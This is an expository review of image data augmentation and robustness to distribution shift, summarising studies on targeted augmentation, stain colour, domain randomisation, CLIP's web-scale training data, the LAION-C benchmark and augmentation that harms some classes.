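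Generic augmentation, such as mirroring, varies features in the lower left of the table. Domain-invariant augmentation is meant to randomise all the features in the right-hand column. Targeted augmentation randomises only those in the lower right.

Let *s* be the features that the augmentation randomises and *r* the features it keeps. The assumption behind targeted augmentation is that, wherever the model will be used,

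$$P(y\mid r,s)=P(y\mid r)$$

Once *r* is known, *s* gives no further information about the label *y*. The augmentation must also be able to change *s* without damaging *r* or making the label wrong. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) makes a similar assumption for simulated scenes, where an object's position might be relevant and its texture irrelevant.

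An augmentation can keep the label correct and still remove useful information. An elephant pasted into a Guatemalan forest is still correctly labelled, but no wild elephants live in Guatemala. Training on such images can teach a model to ignore the background, which would have been a useful clue in a blurry photograph.

Suppose a network has to tell antelopes from deer, which are equally common. In this invented example, 90% of the antelopes are photographed in savanna and 90% of the deer in forest. The network classifies 95% of the sharp photographs correctly, but 30% of all photographs are so blurry that only the background helps to identify the animal.

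| Accuracy on new cameras | Same habitats | Habitats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the background | 93.5% | 69.5% |
| Network trained on random backgrounds | 81.5% | 81.5% |

Randomising the background loses 12 points if the link between species and habitat holds in use, and gains 12 if the link is reversed. The designer can't tell from the training photographs which will happen, and so has to know something about the animals.

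### A linear model with few domains

Gao and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the target depends on the object and on useful attributes μ of the domain, such as its habitat:

$$y=\beta_{\text{obj}}\cdot x_{\text{obj}}+\beta_{\text{rob}}\cdot\mu_{\text{rob}}+\text{noise}$$

Each domain also has useless attributes. All attributes vary between domains with variance τ², and the model observes them only through features with noise of variance σ². Let γ² = τ²/σ². A model that ignores every feature that varies between domains has an expected squared error in new domains that exceeds the best possible by

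$$C=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\lVert\beta_{\text{rob}}\rVert^2$$

Domain-invariant augmentation produces this model, so its excess error is *C* however many training domains there are. Without augmentation, the excess is at least *C*(1 − *D*/*p*), where *D* is the number of training domains and *p*, which is greater than *D*, is the number of features that vary between domains. With targeted augmentation, an upper limit on the excess shrinks roughly as (log *D*)/*D* once *D* is large enough relative to the number of useful features, rather than to *p*.

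The simulations used 5 useful and 500 useless features, with γ² = 10. With 200 training domains, the formulas give an excess of at least 60% of *C* without augmentation and at most 6% with targeted augmentation.

This theory assumes unlimited images from a limited number of domains. Generic augmentation brings no benefit under that assumption because it makes up for a shortage of images, not of domains. In a simulation with only 5,000 images in total, it did reduce the error in new domains, but much less than targeted augmentation did. When there were few domains, domain-invariant augmentation also beat both generic augmentation and no augmentation, even though it discards useful features along with useless ones.

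### Wildlife cameras, tissue slides and bird calls

Gao and colleagues then designed an augmentation for each of three real tasks:

- For photographs from 243 wildlife cameras, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded its species. This varies the trees but roughly preserves the habitat.
- For tissue slides from three hospitals, they varied the colours of the stain and left the shapes of the cells alone.
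- For recordings from nine microphones, they pasted bird calls into other recordings from the same region and imitated changes in the microphone's volume setting.

The table shows results in new domains. The slides column gives accuracy, and the other two give macro F1, which combines missed and false identifications and counts rare species as much as common ones.

| Training | Cameras | Slides | Microphones |
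|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Pasting without regard to habitat | 34.7 | – | 33.7 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation also gave effective robustness on the wildlife photographs, meaning that it improved accuracy on new cameras by more than would be expected from its accuracy on familiar ones. Generic augmentation improved accuracy on new cameras only by the expected amount.

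Ignoring habitat did less harm than expected from the theory. Pasting animals onto any background gave 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on new cameras, and pasting calls into recordings from any region gave 5.9 of the 10 points gained on new microphones. Both beat the best generic augmentation. Most of the benefit therefore came from varying the background at all, perhaps because the animal or call can usually be recognised without the habitat.

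The gains were smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it, targeted augmentation raised the score from 43.5 to 45.5 on new cameras and from 96.0% to 97.1% on the slides.

Designing these augmentations requires detailed information about the data as well as a general idea of the shift. For the wildlife photographs, the designer needs an outline of each animal, a record of which camera took each picture and a list of the species each camera has recorded.

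### Stain colour in pathology

Pathologists usually stain tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns other structures pink. The shades vary between laboratories. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) trained networks for four tasks, including detecting tumours and dividing cells, on slides from one Dutch hospital. They tested the networks on nine sets of slides with different staining, eight of them from other centres.

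Their stain augmentation separates a picture into its two stains, randomly strengthens or weakens each one and recombines them. They state the condition for success as

$$\phi_{\text{augment}}\supseteq\phi_{\text{train}}\quad\text{and}\quad\phi_{\text{augment}}\supseteq\phi_{\text{test}}$$

where φ stands for a range of colours. The augmented colours must include those of both the training and the test slides.

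The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC). With two classes, the AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Training | Average of nine test sets | Lymph nodes from Utrecht |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and quarter turns | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Also scaling, warping, noise, blur, brightness and contrast | 0.72 | 0.18 |
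| All of these and stain colour | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Greyscale images, all of these except stain colour | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Generic changes hardly helped on average, and on the Utrecht slides the networks did worse than guessing. Varying the stain colour nearly solved the problem and reduced performance on slides from the original hospital by less than 1% on average.

The greyscale results are a direct test of the causal assumption, because these networks had no colour information. Tellez and colleagues conclude that colour is useful because the greyscale networks scored lower, but on average they scored only about 0.01 below the networks trained with stain augmentation. For these tasks, randomising the colour therefore risked losing little useful information.

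The designer did not need to know the chemistry of the stains, only that colour would vary. Large random shifts in hue and saturation, which any image library can produce, also averaged 0.95.

### Scans from other hospitals

Scans from different hospitals can differ in sharpness, noise, brightness, contrast and the position of the patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore varied all of these together in *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?* (2019). They trained each network on 8 to 26 scans from one source to outline the prostate or the left atrium of the heart in MRI scans, or the left ventricle in ultrasound. In addition to random cropping, they applied each of nine transformations to every training scan with a probability of one half.

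The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the network's outline *A* and an expert's outline *B*:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The table gives average scores in percent, with random crops in every row.

| Added augmentation | Familiar source | Unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 49.8 |
| Rotation | 85.5 | 54.7 |
| Noise | 90.0 | 59.0 |
| Scaling | 91.0 | 61.3 |
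| Best four transformations | 91.2 | 74.9 |
| All nine | 91.6 | 80.0 |

How much each transformation helped depended on the type of scan. Scaling helped most with ultrasound, while sharpening and contrast mattered more for MRI. On one set of heart scans, no single transformation raised the score above 13%, but all nine together raised it from 4.4% to 65.5%. A likely reason is that these scans differed from the training scans in several ways at once.

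Augmentation helped much less when the network trained on more varied real data. On three unseen sets of prostate scans, the nine transformations raised the average score from 65% to 84% when the network trained on a small set from one source, but only from 87.4% to 89.8% when it trained on 465 scans from medical centres around the world. The larger set already contained many of the differences that augmentation imitates.

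Transformation ranges that work for one organ don't always work for another. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (2020) applied BigAug, a method that stacks similar transformations, to scans of the spinal cord. With the default settings, BigAug worsened results on unseen scans, and the altered images had lost the sharp boundaries that the network was supposed to find. With settings tuned for this task, it improved results. *Learning Semantic Directions for Feature Augmentation in Domain-Generalized Medical Segmentation* (2025) still lists dependence on task-specific settings as a weakness of augmenting medical images. The designer has to know how much an image can change before it loses the evidence for its label.

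### Domain randomisation in robotics

Training robots in a simulator is cheap, but simulated pictures don't look like real ones. Domain randomisation varies the simulated scenes so widely that reality looks like one more variant. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) explains that domain randomisation changes the scene before the simulator draws it, whereas data augmentation changes the finished picture. Domain randomisation can therefore move the camera or the lights, which editing a finished picture can't properly imitate.

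Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate simple objects, such as cones and cubes, on a table. The training scenes were all simulated and had deliberately unrealistic textures, such as random colours and checks. The researchers also varied the lights, the camera and up to ten distracting objects. On real webcam pictures, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

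Removing one kind of variation from training at a time showed which kinds mattered. Without distracting objects in training, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. The error for an object alone on the table rose from 1.3 cm to 2.0 cm with a fixed camera, but only to 1.4 cm without added pixel noise. Results also became much worse with fewer than 1,000 textures.

Even with wide variation, designers still need to know the real setting. Tobin and colleagues placed the simulated camera near the real camera's position and moved it within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual first step as building a simulator close to the real environment and calibrating it, so that the random variations include that environment.

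In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots to test which variations matter for modern models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The table shows average success rates over five tasks, calculated from the published results, for models trained only in simulation.

| Varied in simulation | Success on the real robot |
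|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distracting objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Table height affects the correct movement, because the robot has to reach lower for a lower table. Randomising the height works because the simulator can generate a new correct movement for each height. Ordinary augmentation would keep the old movement as the label and teach the robot to miss. A simulator can therefore vary features that determine the right answer, as long as it also updates the answer.

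The variations don't rank the same way in every study. In *VLK* (2026), a walking robot's success rate rose from 41% to 87% when training varied the lighting, but only to 48% when it varied the camera settings. The test was in simulation and varied the same two things as the training.

Recent work also suggests that varying simulated training images widely helps much less than making them realistic. *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) used a video generator to make simulated scenes lifelike while keeping their shapes and movements. Over eight real-world tasks with ten attempts each, robots succeeded 10% of the time after training on the raw simulation, 20% with random textures and lighting, and 71% with the generated videos.

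Clutter explains part of that difference. For four of the tasks, Huang and colleagues added distracting objects to the generated videos but not to the randomised scenes, and then tested on cluttered tables. On clear tables, the success rates for these tasks were 70% with randomisation and 80% with generated videos. But opening a fridge or a drawer, which requires finding a handle that looks much like the door, never succeeded with randomisation and succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with the videos. The generator was trained on about 130,000 clips of real robots, so this method uses a large amount of real footage in place of guesses about how reality might vary.

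### Learned snow and rain

A generator can also be trained to produce one particular corruption. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a network *G*(*x*, *z*) that adds snow or rain to a clear picture *x* of a traffic sign, where *z* controls how the snow or rain looks. The simplest version draws *z* at random during training. Another version searches for the *z* that most increases the classifier's loss.

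In the heaviest snow, accuracy was about 76% with learned snow, below 70% with clear training images only, and about 55% with AugMix. The results for the heaviest rain were less straightforward:

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Clear images only | 57.9% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Learned heavy rain, random | 59.2% |
| Learned heavy rain, worst case | 62.8% |
| Learned milder rain, random | 66.1% |
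| Learned milder rain, worst case | 70.2% |

Training on random heavy rain, the most obvious choice for this test, gained only 1.3 points over training on clear images. Milder rain worked better. Similarly, the best noise to train on was not always the noise in the test. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that the best strength depends on the type of corruption. The heaviest generated rain may have hidden too much of the sign.

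The comparison puts AugMix at a disadvantage because it omits the method's usual consistency loss. The classifier was also very small, with two convolutional layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the sizes of the gains may not apply to modern networks. More importantly, the generator must be trained on examples of the corruption. Snow is therefore no longer an unseen corruption, and good results in snow don't show how the classifier would perform with mud on the lens.

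### Augmentation that uses scene depth

Physics can take the place of examples when the cause of a corruption is well understood. Standard corruption programs apply much the same blur or fog to the whole picture, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, calculate it from the distance *d*(*x*) between the camera and the object at each pixel *x*:

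$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

*R* is the clear picture, *A* is the light scattered by the fog, and β is how thick the fog is. With β = 0.1 per metre, a car 5 metres away keeps 61% of its contrast and one 30 metres away keeps 5%. Similar calculations can be used to blur objects according to their distance from the plane of focus, or to smear near objects more than distant ones when the camera moves.

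This method needs the depth of the scene, and a full 3D model for new lighting, but no foggy photographs. For ordinary photographs, another network can estimate the depth. In a check on three corruptions, a model's errors with estimated depth and with true depth had a correlation of 0.79.

Kar and colleagues trained a vision transformer to estimate which way each surface in a picture faces, using pictures altered by changes of focus, camera motion and lighting. The table gives its errors, where lower is better. The third column is for pictures that a commercial graphics program put partly out of focus, and the last is for real photographs, with errors measured as angles.

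| Training | Standard corruptions | 3D corruptions | Commercial focus effects | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruptions | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| Standard corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| Standard and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training on the standard corruptions hardly helped against the 3D ones, and adding 3D augmentation lowered the error further. The largest gain was on the commercial focus effects, so the network had learned more than the quirks of one program, though its training had included changes of focus. The network had trained on standard fog but not on depth-based fog, and the average over all 3D corruptions doesn't show whether it improved on the depth-based kind. The 3D augmentation brought no improvement on the real photographs, which were mostly free of corruption.

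## Does augmentation still matter for models trained on web-scale data?

Many image models now train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, some of them blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. If such a model scores well on ImageNet-C, it might be able to handle unfamiliar distortions, or it might only have trained on the ones in the benchmark.

CLIP is the best-studied image model trained on web-scale data. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images. One network turns images into features, another does the same for text, and training brings each image's features close to those of its own caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers train similar models on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, two public collections of captioned web images.

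### Does web data contain the ImageNet-C corruptions?

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found similar pictures for all four families of corruption. This doesn't show how common such images are on the web, but even a tiny share may be enough, since Mintun and colleagues found that a network needs very little exposure to a corruption to adapt to it.

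They then built a new benchmark, LAION-C, with distortions that they expected to be rare on the web. To check this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the means μ and covariances Σ of two sets of image features:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, so the LAION-C images are less like typical web images. But a few close matches among millions of images would hardly change this distance. The distance between averages, which Mintun and colleagues rejected, has the same weakness.

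Li and colleagues also point out that models do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. This gap is weak evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar to the models, because they made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

### Six new distortions

LAION-C uses 273 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Six distortions at five strengths produce about 131,000 images.

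| Distortion | Change to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace small tiles |
| Vertical lines | Short, slightly tilted strokes replace the original detail |
| Glitched | Some regions move sideways and the colour channels separate |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes cover the picture |
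| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover the picture |

The shapes hide 62% of the object on average at the lowest strength and 93% at the highest.

It is safer to call these distortions rare than absent. The program for glitched images, for instance, is based on a public tool for making them. Augmentation can also produce similar images. Stickers look somewhat like the patches that CutMix pastes in, and the shapes hide parts of the picture, as Random Erasing does.

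### How models and people scored

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have since been superseded. They also tested 19 people, who each saw 600 images, for 2.5 seconds per image. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score 6.25%.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ViT-H (CLIP training on LAION-2B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 (ImageNet only) | Best person | Average person |
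|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
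| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best models beat the best people overall, whereas in 2018 people easily beat networks on a type of noise the networks hadn't been trained on. But the models' lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the others (mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images), the best person averaged 64.0% and EVA02-L averaged 63.3%.

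Some of that lead may come from the background. At the highest strength, stickers hide 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that models use whatever background is still visible. They also suggest that some models benefit from pretraining on filling in hidden parts of images. This pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2-L, which also trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes.

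Models and people also tend to fail on different images. If *p*ₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, their error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If a model and a person are each right on 60% of the images, they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agreed on 70%, κ would be 0.375. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images, and the measured values were between about 0.15 and 0.45.

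### Training on the new distortions

Training on the distortions removes most of the errors they cause. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H in the table on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. Its average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. At the highest strength, accuracy rose from 19% to 90% on vertical lines and from 47% to 93% on glitched images.

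The pictures therefore still contained the information needed to recognise most of the objects, but the network had not learned to use it. Mosaics and stickers remained harder, at 81% and 67% over all strengths. The fine-tuning covered all six distortions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on five would have helped with the sixth.

### Does CLIP depend on images like those in the test?

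CLIP does far better than ImageNet-trained networks on sketches and other renditions of objects. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to its training data, and much less to the captions, the loss or the number of images. When the researchers trained CLIP models on ImageNet photographs with captions, the best reached 38.3% accuracy on ImageNet but only 5.0% on sketches.

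Web-scale training sets may contain pictures very close to those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in the ImageNet training set. CLIP was more accurate on sketches that had a close match in its training data.

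To test whether these matches explain its robustness, they added the ImageNet training set to 200 million LAION images. They then removed every training image *x* that was closer to some test image *t* than any ImageNet training image was:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between image features from a CLIP model. Removing close matches to the sketches eliminated 8.3 million training images but lowered the accuracy of a newly trained CLIP only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A typical ImageNet-trained network with the same clean accuracy would score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

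But millions of other sketches and paintings were still in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and used them to select 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from LAION. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on different sets of 57 million images.

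| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Models trained without renditions lost more than half their accuracy on them, while their accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

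The two experiments are compatible. CLIP doesn't need a near copy of a test sketch in its training data, but it seems to need renditions of some kind.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested how far training on other image styles can make up for a missing one. They trained CLIP models on photographs combined with clip art, paintings, infographics and other images, keeping the total number of images comparable.

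| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Variety closed a little over 40% of the gap. It failed for very simple drawings called quickdraws, whose representations inside the network shared few features with those of the other images.

Adding examples of the missing style for only some classes could lower accuracy. Adding sketches of classes that were answer options but were absent from the test sketches lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. The model may have learned that any sketch must belong to one of those classes. Adding sketches of classes that were not answer options raised accuracy to 36.9%. Augmentation could similarly lower accuracy if a developer added noise to the images of only some classes.

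### Better generalisation or familiar images?

These results support the view that web-scale training sets already contain many of the kinds of images used to test models on unseen data, at least for artistic style. The evidence for corruptions is less direct, because neither of the Mayilvahanan studies removed blurred, foggy or compressed photographs. Researchers could run a similar experiment for blur by training a classifier to find blurred images, removing them from LAION, retraining CLIP and testing it on blurred images. If accuracy fell by half, that would suggest much of CLIP's robustness to blur comes from having seen blurred images in training, whereas little change would suggest that training at scale produces a more general robustness.

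Results on LAION-C suggest some general progress too. EVA-G is far more accurate than ResNet-50 on distortions that neither is likely to have trained on. ImageNet-C scores also still help predict accuracy on unfamiliar distortions. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models ranked in the same order on both. If ImageNet-C measured only familiarity with its corruptions, the two rankings should have agreed less.

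We can't attribute this progress to data alone, because the newer models are also larger and use different architectures and training methods. More web data doesn't guarantee a better score. A ViT-B trained with strong augmentation on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of about 14 million images, scored 47.1% on LAION-C. A ViT-B with CLIP training on LAION scored 36.4%, although both models had a clean accuracy of about 85.5%. The CLIP model cuts images into larger patches, which may explain part of the difference.

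Scale has probably brought some general robustness, but high scores on the older benchmarks overstate it.

### Vision-language models on distorted images

Many vision-language models use an image encoder trained much like CLIP. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 kinds of altered images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on MMBench, a test of visual perception, when the images were strongly distorted. They scored between 85% and 91% on clean images.

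| Distortion | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic transformation | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | – |

To put these losses in perspective, Saxena and colleagues divide them by the benefit of having the image at all:

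$$\frac{\text{accuracy lost}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy without the image}}$$

By this measure, strong upsampling removed about two thirds of the image's value. Two Qwen models that reason before answering lost about as much as the ordinary versions.

JPEG compression may have done so little damage because it is common in web training data, where elastic distortion is rare. Saxena and colleagues instead suggest that stretching or resampling an image changes the small patches that vision transformers work with, while compression leaves their layout intact. Both explanations fit the results. The encoder's design also matters. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

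Some other results are harder to interpret. Weak glass blur lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, more than strong glass blur did, so the settings for this corruption may not be in order of difficulty. Flipping images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9, but the questions and answers stayed the same, and a flip can make the original answer wrong if the question asks what is on the left. Saxena and colleagues recommend more geometric augmentation during pretraining but did not test whether it helps.

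### Rotated images

Large models have more trouble reasoning about rotation than recognising rotated pictures. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses pictures whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down. Models could interpret the turned picture when given it, but couldn't predict from the original what it would look like upside down.

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify if a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. GPT-4o was right for 99% of upright photographs and 93% of upside-down ones, but for 69% at 90 degrees and only 19% at 270 degrees. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, also could not reliably distinguish 90 from 270 degrees. People averaged above 97% for every rotation.

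Fine-tuning on rotated images helped models identify 180-degree rotations, but as training continued, each gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270 degrees, and vice versa. Ordinary rotation augmentation is even less likely to teach a model to name the angle, because it keeps the label fixed and so rewards the model for ignoring rotation. The models' internal features often already contain information about the angle. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, a simple linear classifier trained on these features estimated rotation better than the models' written answers did.

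Training on rotated images might still help for some tasks. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) describes a model that estimates which way objects face. The model's accuracy fell sharply on images turned sideways. The paper suggests adding rotated images to the training data as a remedy but leaves this for future work.

### Augmentation during pretraining

Augmentation still helps models trained on billions of images, but the measured gains are small. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) improved a CLIP-style model in steps while keeping the same 2.3 billion training images. One step added strong random crops, changes of brightness and saturation, and horizontal flips. It raised the average score on six ImageNet test sets by 0.7 points. ObjectNet, one of the six, gained 2.4 points, so the other five gained only about 0.4 on average.

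Other steps helped as much or more. Doubling the batch size, which also doubled the number of images processed, added 1.1 points, and finishing at a higher resolution added 1.4. None of the six tests contains synthetic corruptions, so the gain from augmentation could be larger or smaller on noise or blur. The model processed each image about ten times, for a total of 24 billion views, which may be why augmentation still helped.

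Augmentation can matter more than the amount of data for robustness to corruptions. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, compared ViT-B/16 models that were pretrained differently and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
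|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | 81.8 | 58.3 | 47.3 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet-21K with AugReg | 84.5 | 66.5 | 56.8 | 48.4 |
| OpenAI's 400 million web images | 85.3 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 50.7 |
| LAION-2B | 85.5 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 51.1 |

The model trained on ImageNet-21K with AugReg, a combination of augmentation and regularisation, beat the LAION-2B model on ImageNet-C by 3.5 points, even though LAION-2B has more than a hundred times as many images. But the web-trained models were much better on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Hwang and colleagues point out that AugReg includes changes of brightness and contrast, which are also in ImageNet-C. Each pretraining method may therefore have helped most with the kinds of images it included.

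### Augmentation and fine-tuning

Adapting a model to a new task can remove the robustness it gained from web-scale pretraining. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned models on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and measured the average change in accuracy on the other seven.

Models pretrained on LAION-2B started out the most robust, but after fine-tuning they were less robust than models pretrained on smaller datasets. The problem also appeared with 400 million LAION images but not with 100 million, and only in models with CLIP pretraining. Retraining only the last layer was the best remedy for the LAION-2B models. The fine-tuning sets were small, so a developer with plenty of varied data may lose less robustness.

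Fine-tuning on corrupted images had the opposite effect on a model trained on ImageNet with AugReg. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet-C raised its average accuracy on the other seven sets by 5.9 points, more than fine-tuning on any other set did. Part of the gain may come from recognising test pictures rather than from transfer between corruptions and other shifts. Two of the seven sets are cartoon and drawing versions of the same ImageNet photographs, so the model had already trained on some of the test pictures in another form.

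The gains from augmentation during CLIP fine-tuning vary widely between studies. In *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders* (2026), a standard mixture that included AugMix, Mixup and CutMix raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 83.05% to 84.10%. Targeted augmentation also improved CLIP only slightly on photographs from new wildlife cameras.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, report a much larger improvement from hiding the parts of an image that a model relies on most. Their method searches for regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards another class, for example from goose to coot. It fills these regions with blurred or averaged content and trains the model to give the original label anyway, so that the model learns to use the rest of the bird. With a CLIP model, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet and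 18.0 points on ImageNet-R. Accuracy under Gaussian noise also rose by about four points, although the method adds no noise during training. Blurred filling removes fine detail, so some of that gain may come from learning to do without the high frequencies that noise damages most.

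## When does augmentation make a model worse?

Augmentation most obviously harms a model when it changes an image so much that the label is no longer correct. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of handwritten 6s and 9s, and the software turns half of each upside down without changing the labels. Each shape then appears equally often with the label 6 and the label 9, so the network can't do better than guess.

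Crops and colour changes can also make an image's label wrong. A crop from a graduation photograph labelled "academic gown" may contain only the hat. If ripe and unripe tomatoes are separate classes, a random shift in hue can make one look like the other.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) call an alteration *T* of strength α label-preserving if

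$$f^*(T_\alpha(x)) = f^*(x)$$

where *f*\* gives the true label of an image *x*. If this fails and the network still fits every altered image perfectly, the network must have learned something other than *f*\*.

How much an image can be altered before its label becomes wrong depends on the class. Balestriero and colleagues tested six pretrained ImageNet networks on smaller and smaller crops. On average, accuracy began to fall when a crop kept less than about 30% of the image. But the networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the image, while accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. The usual random crop can keep as little as 8%, so it is safe for some classes but mislabels many training images in others.

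One possible remedy is to train the network to be less confident about strongly altered images. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, found that this let them use stronger Random Erasing. The benefit disappeared with the varied operations of TrivialAugment, and lowering confidence too much made networks less robust to common corruptions.

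### Classes that lose accuracy from random crops

An augmentation that raises average accuracy can greatly lower accuracy on some classes. Balestriero and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each random-crop strength they tested. Average accuracy rose as the smallest allowed crop shrank from 100% to 8% of the image, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

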